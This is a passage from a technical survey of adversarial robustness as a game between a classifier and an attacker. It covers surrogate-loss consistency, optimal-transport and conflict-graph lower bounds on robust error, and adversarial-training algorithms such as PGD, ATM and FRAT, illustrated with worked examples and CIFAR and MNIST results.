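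Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that a network assigns to the correct class. Suppose there are three classes and the adversary can reach two points. At the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each. At the second, it gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55. The loss is 0.92 at the first point and 0.80 at the second, so an adversary that maximises the loss chooses the first, which the network classifies correctly, over the second, which it misclassifies.

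With two classes, an attack that finds the true maximum of the loss also finds an error whenever there is one, because a prediction is wrong when its margin is zero or negative, and a strictly decreasing loss is largest where the margin is smallest. An adversary that ignored the loss and looked for the smallest margin would choose the same points, so the learner would still be minimising $R_\phi^\varepsilon$. In the binary game, the proposal therefore changes the learner's problem only if the adversary accepts any error, however slight, instead of looking for the smallest margin.

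An adversary that aims for errors does not make convex losses consistent either. In the three-point example, such an adversary finds an error on every input, but the learner's exponential loss is still only $e^{1/n}$, so the learner has almost no incentive to change its scores. Robey and colleagues object to how the adversary searches for attacks, whereas the consistency results concern the loss the learner minimises. If the two players pursue different payoffs, the minimax theorem no longer applies, and the order of play may matter.

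### Ranking two classifiers by their loss

Consistency concerns only classifiers close to the optimum, but practitioners also compare networks far from it, for instance to decide when to stop training. Le and colleagues ask which losses would always rank two classifiers in the same order as their errors under attack. They allow several classes and measure the budget by any Wasserstein distance, including the $W_\infty$ distance of the surrogate game.

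A surrogate loss ranks every pair of classifiers as the zero-one loss does, on every finite data set and at every budget, only if it is a positive multiple of the zero-one loss plus a constant that may depend on the label. This excludes any loss that is lower for more confident correct predictions, and so excludes all the surrogate losses discussed here, including the $\rho$-margin loss, which is adversarially consistent.

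Le and colleagues also show that, for a class of losses that includes cross-entropy, a classifier that is wrong about nearly every input under attack can have a lower worst-case loss than one that is never wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the classes are far apart and that the scores do not change within $\varepsilon$ of any input. One classifier is right about every input with a margin of 0.01. Another is wrong about 95% of inputs with a margin of $-0.001$, and right about the rest with a margin of 10.

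| Classifier | Adversarial classification risk | Exponential loss | Logistic loss | $\rho$-margin loss, $\rho=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely right about everything | 0 | 0.990 | 0.688 | 0.990 |
| Barely wrong about 95% | 0.95 | 0.951 | 0.659 | 0.950 |

The second classifier has the lower value under all three losses. This doesn't contradict the bound for zero optimal risk, because both classifiers are far from the optimal loss of zero. Under the exponential loss, the second classifier has a loss of 0.951, and its error of 0.95 is almost as large as the bound allows.

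Le and colleagues found the same kind of reversal among trained networks. On the image data set CIFAR-10, they found pairs of networks in which the one with lower cross-entropy under their attacks made more errors under them. Their attacks give only lower bounds on the worst-case cross-entropy and error, so some of these reversals could arise because the search missed the worst attacks, not because the two losses differ.

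## Using attacks to bound the robustness any classifier can reach

For most data, nobody can compute the value of the game exactly, but each player's choice bounds it from one side. The lowest loss the learner can reach against a fixed permitted attack is a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every classifier, and therefore on the value. The adversarial risk of any one classifier is an upper bound on the value. By strong duality, there are attacks and classifiers that bring the two bounds as close together as we like.

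In the game with two bell curves, a budget of 0.5 and the exponential loss, a shift of only 0.25 and the score $f(x)=x$ prove that the value lies between 0.755 and 1.000. Better guesses narrow the interval:

| Adversary's shift | Lower bound | Learner's score | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.755 | $x$ | 1.000 |
| 0.4 | 0.835 | $0.6x$ | 0.887 |
| 0.5 | 0.882 | $0.5x$ | 0.882 |

In the second row both players are off by a fifth, but the upper bound is much more accurate than the lower one. The learner's loss is flat near its minimum, so a small error in the slope barely changes the loss. The adversary's best shift uses its whole budget, and any shorter shift weakens the attack.

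Software that searches for attacks on a neural network may miss the worst one, so a valid upper bound on the damage requires a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted attack can exceed that bound.

### Bell curves in many dimensions

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, find matching bounds for the zero-one loss when each class is a normal distribution in $\mathbb{R}^d$. The classes are equally likely, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a common covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The adversary shifts one class by $-z$ and the other by $z$, which leaves the means at $\mu-z$ and $-(\mu-z)$. If $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$, the learner's best response then has an error of

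$$Q\Big(\sqrt{(\mu-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)}\Big).$$

The adversary chooses the permitted $z$ that makes the square root smallest. Bhagoji and his co-authors show that some linear classifier has exactly this error under the worst attack against it, so the bound is the value of the game. In one dimension, with $\mu=\sigma=1$ and a budget of 0.5, the bound is $Q(0.5)=0.309$, as before.

If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and the adversary may change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, the best attack moves each coordinate of the mean towards zero by $\varepsilon$, or to zero if its absolute value is less than $\varepsilon$. Features whose mean becomes zero no longer help to tell the classes apart.

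Suppose, for example, that one coordinate of $\mu$ is 1 and a hundred others are 0.1. On clean data, the weak coordinates together are as informative as the strong one, and the best classifier has an error of 0.079. An adversary with a budget of 0.1 can erase the signal in all hundred weak coordinates, and no classifier can have an error below $Q(0.9)=0.184$ under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate reaches this bound, but its error on clean data is 0.159 rather than 0.079. The classifier that is best on clean data has an error of 0.262 under attack, because it still relies on the weak coordinates.

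### Conflicts between training examples

The distribution of real images has no known formula, but a data set defines a distribution on finitely many points. For two classes, we can solve the zero-one game on this distribution exactly. Two inputs with opposite labels are in conflict if they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. The adversary can then move both to their midpoint and force an error on one of them. The conflict graph has a vertex for every input and an edge for every conflict.

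Take six inputs on a line and a budget of 1, so that inputs conflict when they are at most 2 apart:

| Input | $-1.5$ | $0$ | $1.5$ | $3$ | $4.5$ | $8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | $+1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ |
| Position after the attack | $-0.75$ | $-0.75$ | $2.25$ | $2.25$ | $4.5$ | $8$ |
| Best classifier under attack | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | right |

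There are four conflicts, one between each pair of neighbours from $-1.5$ to $4.5$. The adversary can't use them all, because it can move each input to only one place. Its best choice is a set of edges that share no inputs, called a matching. The largest matching here has two edges, such as those joining $-1.5$ to $0$ and $1.5$ to $3$. Every classifier makes at least one error on each matched pair under this attack, so its adversarial classification risk is at least $\tfrac26$.

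The learner can reach this bound by accepting errors on the inputs at 0 and 3. Every conflict involves one of these two, so none of the other four inputs conflict with each other. The learner can predict $+1$ from $-2.5$ to $5.5$ and $-1$ elsewhere, which is correct for all four wherever the adversary moves them. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest input is right about all six on clean data but wrong about five under attack.

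The minimum number of inputs to give up equals the size of the largest matching. This is the König-Egerváry theorem on graphs whose vertices fall into two groups with no edges inside either group. To find the inputs, we start at the $+1$ inputs that the matching leaves out. From each $+1$ input we reach, we follow every conflict to a $-1$ input, and from each $-1$ input, we follow the matching back to its partner. The partner always exists, since otherwise we could swap the matched and unmatched edges along the path and get a larger matching.

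The learner gives up the $-1$ inputs that this search reaches and the $+1$ inputs that it does not. This set consists of exactly one input from each matched pair, and it contains at least one input from every conflict. In the example, the search starts at 4.5 and passes through 3, 1.5, 0 and $-1.5$, so the learner gives up 3 and 0.

The least possible error is therefore the size of the largest matching divided by the number of inputs. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal use a similar alternating argument to prove the corresponding formula for general distributions with equally likely classes. Pydi and Jog later extended the formula to classes with unequal probabilities.

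### Replacing errors with cross-entropy

*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same graph gives bounds for the cross-entropy loss. The classifier here gives each label a probability. For two classes, we can write the probability of label $+1$ as $1/(1+e^{-f})$. Cross-entropy is then the logistic loss of the score $f$, so the bound is the value of a surrogate game.

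Let $q_v$ be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of input $v$ anywhere within the adversary's reach. If $u$ and $v$ conflict, both can move to a point where the probabilities of the two labels add up to 1, so $q_u+q_v\le1$. Conversely, the learner can attain any values that satisfy these constraints. At each point, it gives label $+1$ the largest $q_u$ among the $+1$ inputs that can reach the point, and leaves the rest to label $-1$. With $N$ equally weighted inputs, the least possible loss is thus

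$$\min_q\;\frac1N\sum_v-\ln q_v\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad 0\le q_v\le1\quad\text{and}\quad q_u+q_v\le1\text{ for every conflict}.$$

Under the zero-one loss, the learner would maximise the average of the $q_v$ under the same constraints, and some best solution contains only zeros and ones. Under cross-entropy, setting any $q_v$ to zero makes the loss infinite, so the learner has to compromise by keeping every $q_v$ positive. In the six-input example, its best choice is $q_v=0.6$ for the three $+1$ inputs, $q_v=0.4$ for the inputs at 0 and 3, and $q_v=1$ for the input at 8. The average loss is then 0.561.

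The adversary also has to change its attack. If it sends the matched pairs to their midpoints, the learner's loss is $\ln2\approx0.693$ on four inputs and zero on the other two, an average of only 0.462. The better attack uses all four conflicts. It sends two thirds of the input at 0 and all of the input at $-1.5$ to their midpoint, sends the remaining third and half of the input at $1.5$ to theirs, and does the mirror image on the other side. At each of the four midpoints, $+1$ outnumbers $-1$ by three to two, and the learner's average loss is 0.561. This attack still causes errors on a third of the inputs, so it is optimal for both losses.

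The cross-entropy problem is convex, so general-purpose software can solve it, but slowly. In the 2021 paper, Bhagoji and colleagues use a faster method. It first guesses a single value of $q_v$ for each class, based on how common the class is. A maximum-flow calculation then either proves the guess optimal or splits the inputs into two groups, and the method repeats on each group separately. In the example, one split separates the input at 8 from the other five, and the next guess for those five, 0.6 and 0.4, is optimal. On image data, the method was up to 3,000 times faster than a general solver.

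### Bounds for two classes of images

Both papers compute bounds for pairs of classes from three standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They mainly use classes 3 and 7, which are threes and sevens in MNIST, dresses and trainers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. The attack budget is usually measured as the Euclidean distance between images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning 25 pixels from black to white moves an image a distance of 5.

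With 5,000 training images per class, the cross-entropy bound stays at zero until the budget reaches about 3 for MNIST and 4 for CIFAR-10. For Fashion-MNIST, the bound is 0.305 at a budget of 4.6 and 0.401 at 5.0. A classifier that gives both labels a probability of one half for every image has a loss of 0.693, so at these budgets the adversary can remove much of the information in the images.

A bound can also expose a weak evaluation. The 2021 paper reports a loss of 0.387 for a ResNet-50 on the Fashion-MNIST training data at a budget of 5.0, but no classifier can have a loss below 0.401 on those data. Unless the two figures refer to different images, the attack software must have missed some of the worst moves.

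If the budget instead limits the change to each pixel, we learn very little from the bounds. Bhagoji and colleagues found in 2019 that the least possible error for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was almost always zero for budgets below 0.5. At 0.5 it rises to one half, because the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey. For CIFAR-10, the bound rises above zero only after 0.2.

### More than two classes

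With three or more classes, conflicts between pairs of inputs don't capture everything the adversary can do. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding et al., 2023) therefore uses a conflict hypergraph, whose edges can join more than two inputs. An edge joins inputs from different classes if the adversary can move them all to the same point. For a Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$, this means that they all fit in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$.

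Suppose there are three equally likely classes with one input each, at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. With a budget of at least 1, the adversary can move any two inputs to their midpoint. To move all three to the same point, it needs a budget of at least $2/\sqrt3\approx1.155$, the distance from a corner to the centre.

| Budget | Learner commits to one classifier | Learner commits to probabilities | Adversary commits first |
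|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From 1 to just below 1.155 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1.155 or more | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In the middle row, a fixed classifier can be right about only one of the three inputs, since every two of them conflict. A randomising learner can toss a fair coin between two labels wherever two of the inputs can arrive, and is then right half the time about each. If the adversary commits first, it should send half of each input to each neighbouring midpoint, where the learner is again right half the time. (Dai and colleagues give general formulas for the two kinds of conflict, but print the learner's chance of being right as its loss.)

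A learner that may not randomise therefore has a duality gap of $\tfrac16$, even though it may use any classifier. This can't happen with two classes, because labels alternate along every cycle of conflicts, so conflicts can't form a triangle. A matching algorithm finds the best fixed classifier efficiently for two classes, but the problem is NP-hard for three or more.

The best randomised classifier solves a linear program. If $p_v$ is the probability of input $v$, the learner maximises its chance of being right,

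$$\max_{q\ge0}\sum_v p_vq_v\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{v\in e}q_v\le1\quad\text{for every group }e\text{ that can meet}.$$

In the dual program, the adversary divides the mass of all inputs into groups that can meet. If a group contains equal amounts of $k$ classes, the learner has a $1/k$ chance of being right about an input in it. The adversary therefore minimizes the total weight of the groups, where a group's weight is the mass of one of its classes. This total is the learner's chance of being right. In the six-input example, the groups are two pairs and two single inputs, so the learner is right about four inputs in six. In the triangle, three pairs of weight $\tfrac16$ give a total of $\tfrac12$, and one group of three gives $\tfrac13$.

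For general distributions, this grouping becomes a multimarginal optimal transport problem, which couples several distributions at once, here one for each class, rather than the usual two. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) proves that a family of adversarial classification problems is equivalent to problems of this kind, and that solving the transport problem and its dual yields the optimal classifier and the optimal attack. According to Dai and colleagues, these results cover continuous as well as discrete distributions. However, the numerical method used to compute the bounds adds a smoothing term and is exact only in the limit as that term shrinks to zero.

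The linear program is for the zero-one loss. On finite data, the same constraints also work for cross-entropy and any other loss that is a decreasing function of the probability of the correct label.

Large groups take a long time to find. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, computing a bound from pairs alone took about three minutes, and including groups of three took nearly three hours. With groups of four, the calculation had not finished after a day. Leaving out larger groups still gives a valid lower bound, because it removes constraints on the learner. In the three-class experiments, groups of three made a visible difference only once the error exceeded 0.4.

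One way to bound the least error from above is to draw images in random order and keep each one that comes before all the images it conflicts with. No two kept images conflict, so some fixed classifier is right about all of them. For all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues found that an upper bound of this kind nearly met the lower bounds at small budgets, which confirms that little is lost there. The upper bound rose sharply beyond budgets of about 3 for MNIST and 4.5 for CIFAR-10.

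The bounds start only at large budgets because images of different classes are far apart. The average distance from an image to the nearest image of another class ranges from 4.3 to 7.1 across the ten MNIST digits, and from 8.2 to 10.9 across the CIFAR-10 classes. Two images can conflict only if the distance between them is at most twice the budget, so an image at the average distance has no conflicts until the budget reaches 2.2 to 3.5 for MNIST, or 4.1 to 5.5 for CIFAR-10, depending on the class. The closest pairs of classes are fours and nines and sevens and nines in MNIST, and birds and deer in CIFAR-10.

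The best certified networks that Dai and colleagues found on a leaderboard in 2023 were far from these limits. The networks had an error of 0.6 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1 and 0.44 on MNIST at a budget of 2, while the paper gives a lower bound of zero in both cases. The MNIST bound must be slightly higher, at least about 0.001, because the paper's bound for the digits 1, 4 and 7 alone is positive at that budget.

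### From the sample to the underlying distribution

The bounds for those three digits depend on how many images enter the calculation:

| Budget | 1,000 training images per digit | Full training set | Test set, 1,000 images per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0045 | 0.0025 |
| 2.5 | 0.0193 | 0.0260 | 0.0149 |
| 3 | 0.0877 | 0.1098 | 0.0773 |
| 3.5 | 0.2283 | 0.2587 | 0.2181 |
| 4 | 0.4083 | not computed | 0.3987 |

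The full training set has about six times as many images per digit as the sample, and its bound is higher at every budget where both bounds are available. Bhagoji and colleagues saw the same growth in their cross-entropy bounds, although the share of opposite-class pairs in conflict hardly changed with sample size. If that share is one in 10,000, an image has on average 0.1 conflicts in a sample with 1,000 images of the other class, but one conflict in a sample with 10,000. The adversary can therefore match a larger share of the images in the larger sample.

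On average, the least error on a sample can't exceed the least error on the distribution it came from, because the learner can fit its classifier to the particular inputs drawn. So a clearly positive bound is good evidence that the budget is too large for accurate classification. A bound of zero shows only that some classifier is robust on those images, possibly by memorising a ball around each one.

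In high dimensions, the bound computed from samples can be far too low. Suppose both classes have the same standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, so every classifier has an error of one half even without an attack. If we draw 1,000 inputs from each class, the closest pair with opposite labels will typically be about 9.6 apart. The conflict graph therefore has no edges, and the computed bound is zero, until the budget reaches about 4.8. In the 2021 experiments with two overlapping normal classes, the bounds from samples were also too low in 100 dimensions, but close to the true value in two dimensions.

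One way around this problem is to bound the error using assumptions about the class distributions instead of a sample. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives explicit bounds this way from the geometry of high-dimensional distributions. The distribution of photographs is unknown, though, so a bound for them is only as reliable as its assumptions.

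## Training algorithms built on the game

A lower bound on adversarial risk limits how well any classifier can do, but a practitioner still has to find network weights that come close to it. The standard method is adversarial training, in the form Madry and colleagues published in 2018. Several later methods use more of the game's structure, some by letting the learner mix networks and some by keeping an attack from one round to the next and updating it.

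### Standard adversarial training

Let $f_\theta$ be the score function of a network with weights $\theta$. Adversarial training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
2. Attack each example with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting at or near the original input, PGD moves it a short way in the direction that raises the current network's loss, pulls it back if it has gone farther than $\varepsilon$, and repeats this, for example ten times.
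3. Change $\theta$ by one gradient step that lowers the loss on the attacked examples.
4. Discard the attacked examples and draw the next batch.

The learner makes small moves, and the adversary looks for a new best response after each one. Xie and colleagues count $S+1$ gradients per example for an attack of $S$ steps, so training with a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as much computation as usual.

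If the attack in step 2 is exact, the procedure is ordinary minimisation. When the loss is smooth and there is a single worst-case input, Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the loss at that input, with the input held fixed. Step 3 therefore moves $\theta$ downhill on the adversarial surrogate risk, whether or not the adversary's moves converge.

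Frank and Niles-Weed object to how much computation step 2 takes. They say their theorem suggests optimising the network and the perturbations simultaneously, as algorithms for finite-dimensional minimax problems do. Such a method would store an attack distribution and improve it a little in each round, instead of computing a new attack each time. The theorem shows that an optimal attack exists, but not that such a method converges.

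### Why alternating play can cycle

In a game constructed for illustration, every input labelled $+1$ is at $0.5$, every input labelled $-1$ is at $-0.5$, and the budget is 1. The learner uses the score $f(x)=wx$ and the hinge loss, and if several weights fit the data perfectly, it chooses the one closest to zero.

The adversary can move every input to 0, where the loss is 1 for every $w$. A learner that plays $w=0$ has a loss of 1 whatever the adversary does. The game value is therefore 1 in both orders. Now let each player in turn play a best response to the other's last move, starting from the learner's best weight on clean data:

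| Learner's weight $w$ | Adversary moves $+1$ inputs to | Adversary moves $-1$ inputs to | Loss under attack | Learner's next weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2$ | $-0.5$ | $0.5$ | 2 | $-2$ |
| $-2$ | $1.5$ | $-1.5$ | 4 | $2/3$ |
| $2/3$ | $-0.5$ | $0.5$ | 4/3 | $-2$ |

After the third row, play returns to the second row and repeats forever. Each time the learner refits, its loss on the latest attack falls to zero, but the next attack causes an error on every input.

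In the bell-curve game with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the same procedure reaches the saddle point after one round, because the full shift is the worst attack on every increasing score. In the new game, the adversary can push the classes past each other, and the learner's best reply is then to reverse its predictions.

Small steps prevent the cycle. The worst-case loss here is $1+0.5w$ for positive $w$ and $1+1.5|w|$ for negative $w$, so the optimum is $w=0$. If the learner takes a gradient step with step size $\tau$ after each attack, $w$ moves towards zero from either side and then stays within $1.5\tau$ of it.

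### A linear model whose weights keep flipping

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that alternating best responses can fail in this way for a broad class of linear problems. The learner uses $f(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ and minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\mathbf{w}\|_2^2$. Feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ for label $+1$ and $-\mu_i$ for label $-1$, and the features are independent given the label. The adversary can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon$.

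A feature is non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, because the adversary can then cancel or reverse its relation to the label. The worst attack on a linear score shifts feature $i$ by $-y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. If the learner gives a non-robust feature a positive weight, this attack pushes the feature's mean for label $+1$ to zero or below, and the refitted weight is zero or negative. The sign can flip back in the next round. With enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty, the weights never converge.

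At equilibrium, by contrast, the adversary shifts each robust feature by the full $\varepsilon$ but each non-robust feature only by $\mu_i$, which makes that feature's mean zero for both classes. The learner therefore gives it zero weight. Balcan and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists and that every equilibrium has the same classifier, with no weight on non-robust features.

The learner can reach this classifier by substituting the formula for the worst attack into its loss, which gives

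$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\;1-y\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\varepsilon\|\mathbf{w}\|_1\big)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\mathbf{w}\|_2^2,$$

where $\|\mathbf{w}\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Because the attack is now part of the loss, it changes along with $\mathbf{w}$ during the minimisation.

In an experiment on synthetic data, one feature agreed with the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak features were normally distributed with means of $\pm0.01$ and a standard deviation of $0.01$. The attacker's budget was $0.02$, enough to reverse all the weak features. Alternating training gave a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Minimising the substituted loss gave 70% accuracy in both cases, the best that the single robust feature allows.

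The second experiment used the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST, with a budget of $64/255$ per pixel. When the learner took five gradient steps between attacks, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was about 80% with the substituted loss and 20% with alternating training. With only one step, the two methods performed about equally well. Compared with one step, two steps lowered the accuracy of alternating training under attack by about 10 points, and three steps lowered it by almost 20.

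The result for one step, which Balcan and colleagues call surprising, follows from the formulas. The derivative of $\varepsilon|w_i|$ is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, and computing the worst attack first and then differentiating with the attack held fixed gives the same value. A single gradient step is therefore the same in both methods. They differ only when the learner keeps fitting an outdated attack. Standard adversarial training usually takes one step per attack, so these failures are evidence against refitting the network fully to each attack, and much weaker evidence against the standard procedure.

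### Stored attacks and averages

A method that stores its attack can cycle too, even with small steps. In the one-feature game, let the $+1$ inputs be at $p$ and the $-1$ inputs at $-p$. Near the saddle point $w=p=0$, the loss is $1-wp$. If both players take a gradient step of size $\tau$ at the same time, $w$ becomes $w+\tau p$ and $p$ becomes $p-\tau w$. Each step multiplies $w^2+p^2$ by $1+\tau^2$, so the players spiral away from the saddle point. With smaller steps, the path is closer to a circle.

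The centre of that circle is the saddle point, so the average of the players' moves is right even though the moves themselves never are. We can make this precise with the notion of regret, which is how much better a player would have done, per round, with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Suppose that the payoff $L(a,b)$ is linear in each player's choice, and write $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ for the averages over $T$ rounds. If the learner's regret is $r_1$ and the adversary's is $r_2$, then

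$$\max_b L(\bar a,b)-r_2\;=\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T L(a_t,b_t)\;=\;\min_a L(a,\bar b)+r_1.$$

It follows that $\max_b L(\bar a,b)-\min_a L(a,\bar b)=r_1+r_2$. If both regrets tend to zero, the averages approach an equilibrium.

In adversarial training with small steps on the one-feature game, the adversary in the long run sends the $+1$ inputs to $-0.5$ in three quarters of the rounds and to $1.5$ in the rest. Against either attack alone, a learner could reduce its loss to zero. But if the adversary splits the inputs between the two destinations in these proportions, every weight $w$ has a loss of at least 1. The average of the attacks that training discards is therefore an optimal attack on linear scores.

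### Learning how to mix given classifiers

If the learner mixes over a fixed list of classifiers, it chooses only the probability of using each one, and the payoff is linear in those probabilities. Meunier and colleagues give two algorithms for this case. Suppose there are $K$ classifiers with probabilities $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K$, and each classifier has a loss between 0 and $M$.

The oracle algorithm starts with equal probabilities. In each round, a subroutine called the oracle finds an attack that is close to a best response to the current mixture. The learner computes the vector $\mathbf{g}$ of the classifiers' average losses on the attacked data and updates

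$$\lambda\leftarrow\Pi\big(\lambda-\tau\,\mathbf{g}\big),$$

where $\Pi$ selects the nearest vector of probabilities. In the earlier three-point example with a left and a right classifier, suppose that the learner uses the left one with probability 0.9 and that $\tau=0.2$. The best attack gives the left classifier an error of 1 and the right one an error of $\tfrac12$. The update produces $(0.7,0)$, and the nearest probabilities are $(0.85,0.15)$. Further rounds bring the mixture close to a fair coin toss, which is optimal.

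After $T$ rounds with a suitable step size, the best mixture found so far has an adversarial risk at most

$$2\delta+\frac{2M\sqrt K}{\sqrt T}$$

above the optimum, where $\delta$ is the oracle's error. For ten classifiers and $M=1$, the second term falls to 0.01 only after 400,000 rounds. The first term doesn't shrink at all, and exact attacks can be very hard to find. Meunier and colleagues show that attacking a mixture of linear classifiers is NP-hard in general, because choosing the direction that fools the most classifiers amounts to training a linear classifier with the zero-one loss.

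Their second algorithm replaces the worst point in each ball by a weighted average over $m$ random points that favours high losses. If $u_{ij}$ is the $j$th random point within reach of input $i$, and $\ell_k$ is the loss of classifier $k$, the learner minimises

$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\ln\bigg(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\exp\Big(\frac1\alpha\sum_{k=1}^K\lambda_k\,\ell_k(u_{ij})\Big)\bigg).$$

This expression comes from penalising the adversary, in proportion to $\alpha$, for concentrating its attack on few points. For two points with losses of 1 and 0.5, it is 0.93 when $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.99 when $\alpha=0.01$, so it approaches the maximum loss as $\alpha$ shrinks. It is smooth and convex in $\lambda$, so accelerated gradient descent has an optimisation error of order $1/T^2$ after $T$ steps.

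However, the approximation requires many samples. The bound on the sampling error contains the factor $e^{M/\alpha}/\sqrt m$, so with $M=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, we would need hundreds of millions of points around each input for the bound to be useful. Random points also rarely make good attacks on images, so Meunier and colleagues replaced them with five short runs of PGD in their image experiments.

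For neural networks, a heuristic that Xie and colleagues call ATM trains the classifiers as well as their probabilities in the mixture. It attacks each batch against the current mixture, then picks one network at random and updates it by a gradient step. It occasionally updates the probabilities too. With a single network, this is standard adversarial training.

Meunier and colleagues tested the heuristic on CIFAR-10 with a budget of $8/255$ per pixel. Robust accuracy was more than 1% higher with mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 networks than with standard adversarial training, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Training took four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They compared the better of only two runs for each method, and write that precise conclusions are difficult to draw.

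### Training the networks and the mixture together

The algorithm of Xie and colleagues, FRAT, updates the networks and their probabilities in every round. Let $\hat L(\theta_j)$ be the average loss of network $j$ on the attacked examples, and let $\lambda_j$ be its probability. The updates are

$$\theta_j\leftarrow\theta_j-\tau\,\nabla\hat L(\theta_j),\qquad \lambda_j\leftarrow\frac{\lambda_j\,e^{-\tau'\hat L(\theta_j)}}{\sum_k\lambda_k\,e^{-\tau'\hat L(\theta_k)}}.$$

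For example, if two networks have equal probabilities and losses of 1 and 0.5, the choice $\tau'=1$ changes the probabilities to 0.38 and 0.62.

The adversary draws each attacked input from the ball around the original, with a density proportional to $e^{\ell/\beta}$. Here $\ell$ is the expected loss at the attacked input under the average of all the learner's mixtures so far, and a small $\beta$ concentrates the density near the points with the highest loss. The algorithm samples from this density by running PGD with added noise, which takes about as long as ordinary PGD. Game theorists call this kind of response to an opponent's average past play fictitious play.

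Xie and colleagues prove that the time averages of both players' moves approach an equilibrium, with a duality gap that shrinks as $1/T$, up to a logarithmic factor. Their proof splits the gap into one term for each player, much as in the regret argument. But the result is for a continuous-time version of the algorithm in which the learner starts from a distribution covering every possible setting of the network's weights.

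This rate is proved for networks that move at a speed of order $1/T^2$. Over a run of length $T$, each network's weights therefore move a distance of order $1/T$, so they barely change. The theorem thus describes a learner that finds good networks by reweighting a large set that already contains them, while the practical algorithm has only a handful of networks and relies on gradient steps to improve them. The bound also contains a term roughly proportional to the number of weights, which is about 11 million for a ResNet-18.

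In their synthetic experiment, methods that trained the classifiers as well as reweighting them did much better than the two algorithms of Meunier and colleagues that only reweight 20 fixed linear classifiers. The results of those two algorithms also varied greatly between runs. FRAT had the highest robust accuracy for large budgets.

Xie and colleagues compared FRAT on image classification with standard adversarial training, ATM, and BAT, the two-network method of Pinot and colleagues. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly. "Attacked" means that the images were perturbed by a combination of two strong versions of PGD.

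| Method | Networks | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 80.6 | 47.6 | 54.1 | 23.2 |
| BAT | 2 | 80.6 | 45.0 | 52.5 | 22.5 |
| ATM | 2 | 79.6 | 47.3 | 54.9 | 23.7 |
| ATM | 4 | 79.2 | 47.3 | 54.2 | 24.2 |
| FRAT | 2 | 81.1 | 48.5 | 54.6 | 23.9 |
| FRAT | 4 | 81.6 | 49.4 | 55.6 | 25.5 |

With four networks, FRAT gained 1.8 points over standard training on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100. Each iteration on CIFAR-10 took 3.19 seconds instead of 0.72. ATM did slightly worse than standard training on CIFAR-10, so its earlier gain of more than 1% did not reappear.

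FRAT's improvement is hard to attribute to the game. The adversary was supposed to respond to the average of all past mixtures, but in the image experiments Xie and colleagues used only the latest one. They also point out that a defender doesn't need to store the attack distribution. The resulting method trained a mixture of networks against noisy PGD, which is close to standard adversarial training with more networks. The experiments did not compare this mixture with a larger single network or with an average of the four networks' scores, so the extra parameters may explain the gain.

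These scores are from 2023 and come from small networks trained with a basic recipe. Meunier and colleagues had already listed extra unlabelled data and other architectures as ways to improve on similar results, and had found that a wider network could be more robust. The table therefore compares methods of that time, and its absolute accuracies are out of date as a measure of what adversarial training can achieve.

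### Clouds of particles

García Trillos and García Trillos (2023), in *On adversarial robustness and the use of Wasserstein ascent-descent dynamics*, keep the attack distribution and represent it by several movable copies of each training input. The copies of one input share its probability mass, so the adversary can split an input among several destinations, as optimal attacks sometimes require. In the one-feature game, two copies of each input would be enough to store the averaged attack, with three quarters of the mass on one and a quarter on the other.

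The adversary in their main example has no fixed budget $\varepsilon$. It pays a price $c\,\|\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x}\|^2$ for moving an input from $\mathbf{x}$ to $\mathbf{x}'$, and a larger $c$ makes it weaker. Let $U$ be the loss at a copy's current position minus this price, and let $\omega$ be the copy's mass. In each round, every copy moves uphill and gains or loses mass:

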